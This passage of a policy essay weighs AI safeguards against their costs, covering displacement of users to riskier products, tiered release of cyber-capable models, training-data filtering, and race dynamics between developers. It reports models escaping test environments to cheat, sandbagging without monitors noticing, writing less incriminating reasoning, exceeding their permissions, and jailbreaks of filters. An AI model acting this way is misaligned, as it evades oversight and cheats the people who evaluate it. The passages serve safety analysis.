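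Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 wasn't purely a safeguard, since the models also differed in tone and ability. But OpenAI's clinicians had judged GPT-5 better in hard conversations about suicide and psychosis, so people who returned to GPT-4o were using a less safe model by that measure.

Bringing the old model back could still have been the safer choice. Suppose total harm is 1 when everyone uses the old model, a new model halves the harm per user, and 10% of users refuse to accept it. If those users keep the old model, total harm is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. If the developer removes the old model and they all move to a companion app three times as harmful as the old model, the total is 0.75. If they all accept the new model after a few weeks of complaint, it is 0.5. If some move to the app and the rest accept the new model, keeping the old model is safer only when more than one in five of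 the objectors would move.

### Age checks on pornography sites

Age-verification laws for pornography sites show what can happen when one product adopts a strict safeguard and a close substitute does not. Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023, and more than 20 states followed. Lang, Listyg and colleagues studied Google searches for the two largest such sites in the United States, only one of which complied with the laws (*Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, 2026; first published as a preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, 2025).

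The researchers used a synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without a law. For a state with a law, they combined data from states without one into a stand-in, then compared the state with its stand-in after the law took effect. They registered their plan in advance and repeated the analysis under many different assumptions.

Three months after the laws passed, searches for the compliant site had fallen by 51%. Searches for the non-compliant site had risen by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, by 23.6%. Lang and colleagues think total consumption probably fell.

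The two percentages have different bases, so it doesn't follow that nearly everyone who left the first site went to the second. If both sites began with 100 searches, the first lost 51 and the second gained 48. But if the second began with 50, it gained 24, so more than half of the searches the first site lost went somewhere else or stopped.

The formula's result depends on whether users who leave switch to the alternative or give up. Suppose the alternative were three times as harmful and the safeguard removed all the harm for those who stayed. If 51% of users left and all of them switched, total harm would rise by 53%. If half of those who left gave up instead, it would fall by almost a quarter.

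Searches are an imperfect measure of use, although Lang and colleagues found that they closely tracked visits to these sites. The data also don't separate adults from children, so a law might have kept out many of the children it was meant to protect while the adults switched sites. The fall in searches also reflects blocking by the sites themselves, as well as people's reluctance to show identification. Ford (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, notes that many sites, including Pornhub, blocked everyone in many of the affected states instead of checking ages.

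The analogy fits some AI safeguards better than others. Requiring identification from every chatbot user would resemble the age checks, and many people would probably leave if a similar product didn't require it. A filter that interrupts one session in 20 is a much smaller burden. Switching assistants is also harder than switching video sites for someone whose assistant has stored months of their work. This suggests that developers should require identification only from people who want access to something restricted, as Anthropic does for biologists.

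### How much worse the alternatives are

Displacement can raise total harm only if k is above 1, and the evidence on k is mixed. In the mental-health tests described earlier, the role-play model Sao10k Euryale made suicide conversations worse at least seven times as often as GPT-5 did, while the support chatbot Ash gave harmful replies about a thirtieth as often. A vulnerable person who left ChatGPT could therefore be in much more danger or much less, depending on what they used instead.

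Open-weight models differ widely in how well they resist antisemitic and dangerous requests. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gave the models it tested scores ranging from 57 out of 100 for Google's Gemma-3 to 84 for Microsoft's Phi-4. If the missing points are counted as failures, Gemma-3 failed 2.7 times as often as Phi-4, although the score doesn't measure harm to users.

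Most people who leave a large assistant probably go to another large assistant. Suppose nine in ten of them choose one that is no more harmful than the original was before the safeguard, and one in ten chooses a product seven times as harmful. The average k is then 1.6. A safeguard that removes 30% of the harm reduces total harm if fewer than a third of users leave, while one that removes 5% does so only if fewer than 7.7% leave. Nobody has published figures showing that a filter on a leading assistant drove away a third of its users, so the fourth premise looks weak for safeguards that prevent a lot of harm. The premise is more plausible for a minor safeguard on a companion app, whose users may see a less guarded role-play model as the obvious replacement.

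### Guarded products that keep growing

The most popular AI products already have substantial safeguards, and the products have kept growing. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by half between October 2025 and September 2026, while OpenAI was tightening how it responds to people in distress. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

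These figures are evidence against any claim that safeguards make a product unsellable, but safeguards may still drive some users away. If demand for AI doubles and a filter drives away a tenth of a company's customers, the company still grows by 80%. Improvements to its models over the same months could also hide the loss. ChatGPT's growth doesn't show whether the users most at risk stayed, because they are a tiny part of the total.

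Anthropic's revenue is particularly hard to interpret. By the end of July, customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only about five weeks because of the suspension, and they could buy other Claude models throughout. Revenue also doesn't show how many users left, since increased spending by one large software company could outweigh the loss of thousands of biologists.

A developer could measure the effect directly by giving a randomly chosen half of its users a stricter filter and counting how many in each half were still active three months later. Kireyev notes that experiments on refusals can be unethical when they require a model to answer dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. That objection is weaker when the safeguard is new and the other half keeps the existing version for a while. If about 80% of users would normally still be active, 10,000 people in each group would be enough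 to detect a loss of 2.4 percentage points, the limit for the weaker safeguard when k is 3. The developer would still have to ask those who left whether they had stopped using chatbots altogether and, if not, which product they now used.

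## What safety work is possible at each level of release

Developers can choose a level of release between giving a model to nobody and giving it to everyone. At each successive level in the table, more people can use the model, and the developer can see and correct less of what they do with it.

| Level | Who can use the model | What the developer can observe and correct | Safety work that still has an effect |
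|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Staff and invited researchers | Everything, if it has set up monitoring; it can stop the model at once | Alignment training, isolation, monitoring, narrow permissions |
| Vetted customers | Approved organisations and individuals | Most use, through the records it keeps; it can cut off a single customer | Alignment training, monitoring, identity checks, account security |
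| The public, with safeguards | Anyone, sometimes only for a fee | Most use, though far too much for people to read; a repair reaches every user at once | Alignment training, automatic monitoring, filters, less over-refusal |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Almost nothing; it can't change copies that people have downloaded | Filtering of training data, testing before release, the decision whether to publish |

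The boundaries between the levels are blurry. OpenAI makes its GPT-6 Astra model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so two paying customers can get different answers from the same public product.

### Internal use

A developer can record everything an internal model does, but only if it has set up the monitoring, which OpenAI hadn't done for the tests that led to the July breach. The company now requires models of this kind to pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use them, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra.

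OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one test that could catch a dangerous model at this stage. OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July breach and added tempting ways to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to get into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials. Astra never did, but a test modeled on the July breach may miss other kinds of failure.

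Monitoring has become less dependable, though. Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning, and when testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. The developer can therefore tell less about what the model is doing at every level of release where monitoring relies on reading the model's reasoning.

A model without public users can still benefit the public, for example by helping to produce a proof that others can check. Exame reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, with help from a research version of Claude. Volunteers who maintain proof-checking software said they had verified it.

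### Claude Mythos Preview and vetted access

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says it did so because the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company had no safeguards that would reliably stop misuse. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers got a similar model.

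Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Most of these counts come from Anthropic and its partners, who keep the details secret until users have installed fixes. The best check so far is of open-source software. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases, examined 1,752 of these flaws. They found that 1,587 were real and confirmed 1,094, or 62% of those examined, as high or critical. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are that serious.

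Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic expected more fixes soon, since most reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. With 455 flaws still unfixed, another person writing repairs would have helped more than a model better at finding flaws.

Mythos Preview had very few users, but a repair to Firefox protects everyone who installs it. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In the harm-avoided formula, N should therefore count the people who depend on the repaired software, because counting only the model's users would make the project look almost worthless.

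Vetting becomes harder as more people gain access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October. The lowest covers defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. The middle tier is for teams that look for weaknesses by attacking systems with the owner's permission, and it allows up to 75 users per organisation. The highest covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and allows 25 users per organisation.

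Suppose each approved user has a 1% chance a year of having their account stolen. An organisation with 25 users then has a 22% chance of at least one theft, and one with 75 users has a 53% chance. Across several thousand users, a theft is almost certain. Anthropic therefore requires organisations in the upper tiers to run background checks and control the devices their staff use, and it keeps records to detect misuse by approved users.

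### One model at two levels

In June, Anthropic released one model at two levels of access. Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing members with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters. Anthropic says the two performed about equally well in sessions that no filter interrupted. It also planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology filters off and the cybersecurity filters on.

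Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the public version came less than three months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release. A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for general access and that it knew of no other developer that had. Fable's filters may have met that standard by blocking many harmless requests along with the harmful ones, but outsiders couldn't tell what else had changed in that week.

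Anthropic's evidence included a bug bounty, in which outsiders tried to defeat the safeguards for a reward. In more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that works on harmful requests in general. But even if testers found one every 330 hours on average, they would have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours, and public attackers could soon spend far longer trying. The UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

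Because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, better alignment training improves both. A more precise filter helps only Fable's users. Better vetting reduces the misuse of Mythos but does nothing about people who bypass Fable's filters.

In September, OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version helped with defensive tasks such as checking code for security but wouldn't create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Fortune (2026) reported that the small group of testers given the full capabilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, most of which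 OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters may catch some of the requests that the models don't refuse. OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorized actions whenever a customer's copy uses tools, much as it does internally. When the monitor flags a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review it before it continues. In the API, a flagged task stops. OpenAI admits that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by defenders.

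### A release held back

Shelving a model can protect the public from its faults, but similar capabilities may reach the public anyway. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in late September for exceeding its scope, had also become better at complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*.

Shortly afterwards, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to Astra in coding and computer use at about a fifth of the price. It was safer than the Sol model it replaced, with a failure rate of 4.3% in a stress test of computer use, compared with 17.4% for the older model. Astra's rate was 2.4%, though that figure apparently refers to the GPT-6 version already on sale.

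OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after holding back its predecessor (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new Astra scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost. The delay didn't keep stronger models from the public for long, and it was worthwhile if OpenAI used it to stop the model exceeding its permissions.

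Both GPT-6.2 models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*. If the version of GPT-6.2 Sol that OpenAI added to ChatGPT on 23 November is as capable as the professional one, OpenAI put a Critical model in a mass-market product about twelve weeks after announcing its first. Only the safeguards prevent the public from using the most dangerous capabilities.

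### When anyone can download the model

Users of an open-weight model can leave out external filters and can often undo its trained refusals. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the available safeguards for open-weight models as immature.

Safety work done after an open-weight model is released can still prevent accidents. A clinic that runs the model will probably install a new version that gets drug doses right. Such work does much less to prevent misuse, because a swindler can keep the old version if the new one refuses to help him.

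Before release, a developer can test what a determined person could make the model do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models and reported that even versions deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its high-risk thresholds. If a model fails such a test, the developer may have to keep its weights private. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights are openly released, even with safeguards.

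Publishing weights also helps safety research. Much of the work on transfer described earlier used open-weight models because researchers could retrain them and examine their parameters without permission.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the available text and others on text without documents related to biological threats.

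The filter kept documents containing fewer than two terms from a list, which were roughly 92% of the total. The strict version dropped the rest. A milder version, for the last phase of training, ran the rest through a small classifier and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers tested what the models had failed to learn by asking biology questions that are related to weapons work but harmless in themselves. They started from a public test with four options per question, which was easy to game because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second test they had the models assess each answer separately.

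On that second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing knowledge, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated text quickly weakened those added safeguards but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

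But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. An additional safeguard reduced this problem, but none of the defences withstood every combination of attacks. The questions also test factual knowledge only, which is a small part of making a weapon, and the models were much weaker than frontier models.

The ability to use supplied information could be an advantage in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and let trusted users connect it to a restricted database. Vetted biologists would get a useful assistant, and someone who got past the public version's filters would reach less of the dangerous knowledge.

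Two later studies reached different conclusions about how long the protection lasts. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses but stayed about as good at others, and the effect was greater in larger models. However, further training restored almost all the lost ability at modest cost. They estimate that someone with suitable data and skills could also cheaply reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

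In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second step to filtering: during training, they repeatedly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text. They tested this on medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At a billion parameters, the model needed over 20 times as much further training to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. That is a large improvement, but filtering alone requires so little further training to undo that a determined group may still be able to do 20 times as much.

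Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A model can be a good general assistant without knowing much virology. Hacking ability is harder to remove on its own because, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities come from its general skill at coding and reasoning. Without those skills, the model would have little commercial value.

### How long a restriction protects anyone

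A restriction on a closed model stops determined attackers only until they can get a similar model without safeguards. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had given a lag of about a year, based on Epoch's 2025 data. The two estimates may use different methods, so the gap hasn't necessarily shrunk by two-thirds.

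Mythos Preview was announced in early April 2026, so four months later was early August and a year later will be April 2027. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Open-weight models may also lag by more or less in hacking than in general ability.

If the lag is four months, a filter that a developer carries over from each model to the next will always protect against misuse of the latest four months of progress, but attackers can get anything older elsewhere. The lag matters much less for ordinary faults, because someone who asks ChatGPT about a drug dose benefits from a correct answer regardless of what other models exist.

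How quickly defenders repair flaws matters as much as how much time they have. If maintainers took about six weeks to fix those 75 open-source flaws, at that pace they would fix about 200 of an estimated 3,900 serious flaws in four months, and about 600 in a year. If they worked three times as fast, they would fix about 600 in four months. A safety researcher who helps maintainers test and install repairs may therefore do more good than one who strengthens the filter that keeps the model from the public.

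A company can fix a browser in two weeks, but nobody can protect a population against a new disease that fast. This makes a four-month restriction on biological help less useful unless governments use the time to prepare. It also gives developers more reason to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of open-weight models altogether.

### Objections to restricted access

Vetting can favour large firms and rich countries. The first Glasswing partners were mostly large American companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and says selective access also lets the companies make money from models too dangerous for general sale. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the June expansion covered more than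 15 countries, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access. The expansion still left out most of the world. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier together with the US government, so a power company in a country on bad terms with Washington may have little chance of approval.

Repairs reach more people than access does, which partly answers this objection. A clinic in Nairobi is safer when Microsoft repairs Windows, even if nobody there can use Mythos. Anthropic also admits individuals to its lowest tier and has offered $35 million in credits to groups that help open-source maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. But the clinic's own software gets no such help, and Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will probably need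 the most advanced tools. The programme included about 200 organisations in June, at most one in 1,000 of those.

Identity checks also reduce privacy. An individual who applies to Anthropic's programme needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and Anthropic keeps records of most participants' use. A researcher who works under a pseudonym, or who fears her own government, may reasonably refuse. The checks affect few people, since nobody needs approval for everyday tasks such as reviewing code. The loss of privacy would be a bigger problem if developers extended the checks to subjects that ordinary users ask about.

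Defenders may be attacked while they wait for access to a restricted model. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier in two days and the middle tier in two weeks, but the middle tier has been taking longer. Willison accepted the original restriction, arguing that the software industry needed time to prepare (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Even without Mythos, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code, which they could repair without waiting for volunteers. The case for delay lasts only while attackers lack an equally good model. After that, the restriction mainly hinders defenders, so developers should relax it as open-weight models catch up.

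Restricting outside access doesn't reduce the risks of internal use described earlier. A developer that withholds a model from the public because of its hacking ability should therefore give the staff who use it narrower permissions and monitor their use more closely than it did with earlier models.

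## Staying competitive in order to influence others

A developer that withholds a model may lose customers to its rivals, as well as influence over how those rivals behave. Some people who care about safety therefore argue that a leading product is worth having even if it does nothing for its own users' safety, because its developer can use its position to make other companies' systems safer.

### The argument and what it has to show

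The argument has four premises.

1. **Revenue.** Training and studying frontier models takes billions of dollars, which a developer can raise only with a leading product.
2. **Researchers.** Strong researchers want to work on the best models, so a company that falls behind loses them.
3. **Imitation.** Rivals copy the safety practices of a company that is winning.
4. **Government.** Officials listen to the companies that build the most capable systems.

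If all four hold, a safety-minded developer should accept some risk from its own models to keep its place.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives his company's version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and it asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them to join. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He calls this the Race to the Top and says it "works better if you are the leading company", but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

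A company making this argument has to weigh that influence against the risk it accepts. Suppose a careful company's rivals pose a 10% risk of catastrophe, and its influence would lower that to 8% if it were in first place or 8.5% if it were in second. Dropping a safeguard would keep the company in first place but add one percentage point to the risk from its own models. That is more than the half point of risk it would remove by staying first, so it should keep the safeguard and accept second place. A good case for being near the front is therefore not enough to justify dropping a particular safeguard. Amodei says that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

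A company's competitive position is also different from its number of users. Anthropic has far fewer customers than ChatGPT has users, yet the heads of larger companies publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals in September. Anthropic's influence seems to come from its capable models and business revenue. The indirect argument supports having a billion users only if a company needs the revenue from them to fund its research.

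### A race between two teams

Keeping up with rivals can make everyone less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

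Each team values building a working AI itself at 1, a rival building one at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Say team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0, and B can win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning that way is worth about 0.5 to B, while letting A win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so B will race. If A lowers its safety to 0.6, B would have to go below 0.3 to win. That is worth slightly less than 0.3 to B, and letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so B has no reason to race. A wins with a 40% chance of disaster. In general, up to a maximum of 1:

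Winner's safety = lead / enmity

With an enmity of 1, the same lead of 0.3 would give a safety level of only 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

The formula partly supports the argument for staying competitive, because a leader with a longer lead can take more precautions and still win. But it also shows how a company that joins the race to make it safer could make it more dangerous. If a third team enters with a capability of 0.7, A's lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1. At an enmity of 0.5, A's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. This happens because the model assumes that the newcomer would cut its own precautions to win. A company that credibly refused to do so would put less pressure on the leader, but it would also be less likely to win.

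### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities are random. In the table, each team's capability can be anywhere between 0 and 2, and enmity is 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
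| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk in every row. In the first row, each of five equally placed teams expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it loses less by making its own AI dangerous. There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a larger field then makes the winner more likely to be strong enough not to need shortcuts.

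More information also raises the risk here, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. With five fully informed teams, halving the enmity between them would lower the risk from 67% to 45%.

Companies have recently disclosed more about their progress. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI has decided to publish its models' text-prediction scores, although they are commercially sensitive, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In the race model, disclosures like these increase the danger. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and real companies that made one would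 need this information to check that a rival had slowed down as promised. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

### What a developer does with cheaper safety

In the race model, a team can only choose how much safety to give up. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) adds the possibility of investing in safety. Each company divides its computing between performance and safety, and a more capable system may be harder to make safe. A simplified version is:

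Safety = A × X^α / P^θ

X is the computing spent on safety, P is performance, and A is the quality of the available safety methods. The exponent α sets how quickly extra computing improves safety, and θ sets the size of the safety tax. If θ is zero or negative, the tax is small or absent.

As an invented example, let α and θ both be 1, and let performance equal the computing used for it. A company that splits 100 units of computing evenly between performance and safety has a performance of 50 and a safety of 1. Researchers then double A.

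| How the company responds | Computing for safety | Performance | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the even split | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| Moves some computing to performance | 40 | 60 | 1.33 |
| Keeps safety where it was | 33 | 67 | 1 |

In the middle row, the company uses part of the improvement in safety methods to build a more capable product. In the last row, it uses the whole improvement for capability, as a company might if its customers or regulators demanded a fixed level of safety. In Shlegeris's example, by contrast, the company accepts a fixed loss of usefulness, so the whole improvement goes to extra safety. A researcher who reduces the usefulness lost to safeguards should therefore ask what determines a company's level of safety. If a company keeps safety fixed and makes its product more capable, its rivals may cut precautions to keep up.

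### Money, researchers and governments

Anthropic's record partly supports the premise about revenue. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company worked on interpretability for about four years before the research had any commercial value, and that it published all the research. But Anthropic had no product for sale for roughly the first two of those years, so investors must have paid for the early work.

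A company may also be able to slow down without losing its investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, WPXI reported. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

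On recruitment, a commenter on *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* says that the strong researchers he knows mostly want to build very capable AI with some care, and that many have moved to Anthropic from rivals, though he admits they aren't a random sample. A reputation for safety can also make people leave if they think a company no longer deserves it. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that two Anthropic employees resigned around the beginning of September. One warned that AI companies were building systems they might not be able to control, and the other said the companies were underinvesting in safety.

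Governments listen to leading developers but don't necessarily do what they ask. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and that governments needed a larger role. President Trump still rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. A leading position can also make a company's advice look self-serving. Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies begging for regulation came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

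### Safety frameworks and the pause pledge

The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence for the premise about imitation. In a framework, a company says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what protections it will then require. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to write their own. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 and that most risk management is still voluntary.

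Anthropic's part in this is hard to separate from other causes. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea without having a product. The governments behind the Seoul summit also put pressure on companies that might have ignored Anthropic. A company also doesn't always need a leading position to be imitated. Google drew on the method in *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published three months before it released Claude.

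Competing AI developers became less willing to promise to pause. Anthropic's 2023 framework committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards couldn't keep up. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

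This fits the race model, in which the size of a team's lead limits how much it can do for safety. It fits less well with the argument about influence. The pledge was the most demanding practice Anthropic had offered the industry, but after more than two years Anthropic had moved closer to OpenAI's position instead of the other way round. Anthropic did delay training voluntarily nine months later, but rivals can't rely on a voluntary delay as they could on a standing promise, because they don't know whether it will happen again.

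### From the September calls to December

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

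Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating safety standards and the pace of progress among democratic countries, and seeking agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first of these alone. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from those available then. After the Hugging Face breach, he feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

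According to Business Standard, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry standards body. Soon afterwards, TechRadar noted that none of the companies had named a model it would delay.

| Proposal in September | What had followed by early December |
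|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic had begun working with them; OpenAI had named four groups, with restrictions on their access |
| Slower progress | Anthropic had delayed one training run and adopted a waiting period for new models |
| Common standards | OpenAI had proposed limits on capability, with no means of enforcement |
| Agreements with authoritarian countries | The White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |

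Amodei's proposal on evaluators is the clearest case of imitation, because Altman accepted it in almost the same words. Critics later complained that OpenAI's arrangements fell short of the promise.

Anthropic's six-week delay was a real but small sacrifice. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and the delay was about 6% to 12% of that time. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as a year ago, losing six weeks in a year would still leave it progressing about 1.8 times as fast. Smaller research projects also continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). However, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

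The waiting period gives a rough idea of how much competition limits a voluntary measure. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days when the new model is much more capable. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore less than a quarter of the one he would impose on everyone.

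OpenAI slowed down more because of accidents than because of Anthropic's example. It had delayed its largest training runs after the July breach, before Amodei's essay. In September, after another incident, it stopped training its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI published its proposal to limit capability a few hours after Amodei's second essay, but its chief scientist had presented the idea eight days earlier. Diario TI notes that OpenAI didn't specify in the proposal where the first limit should be.

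Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all launched or expanded products in early October, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Anthropic wasn't necessarily being hypocritical, because the model it launched was small and cheap and didn't advance the frontier.

### Safety work that speeds up deployment

Even if careful companies influence their rivals, their safety work may do harm by making dangerous products ready to sell. A developer bears only part of the loss from a catastrophe, so it will accept more risk than the public would. Suppose it launches any model with less than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its new model has a 20% chance, so the developer doesn't launch it. Safety researchers then reduce the chance to 4%, and the developer launches the model, which raises the risk to the public from zero to 4%.

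The safety methods that spread most easily are often those that improve the product, so they are also the most likely to speed up deployment. Preference training, for example, helped make assistants pleasant enough to sell. The danger is greatest when researchers fix the faults that customers notice and leave the hidden ones.

The best reply is that another company might have launched a dangerous model anyway. If there is a 50% chance that a rival would launch a model with a 20% risk, the expected risk without the research is 10%. With these numbers, the research lowers the risk whenever the rival's chance of launching is above 20%, provided the safer model replaces the dangerous one. A rival's chance of launching seems likely to be that high while several companies are only months apart, but this would be less likely under an enforced agreement to slow down. The objection is also weaker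 for safeguards that customers don't want, such as costly monitoring of internal agents.

### Looking safer than it is

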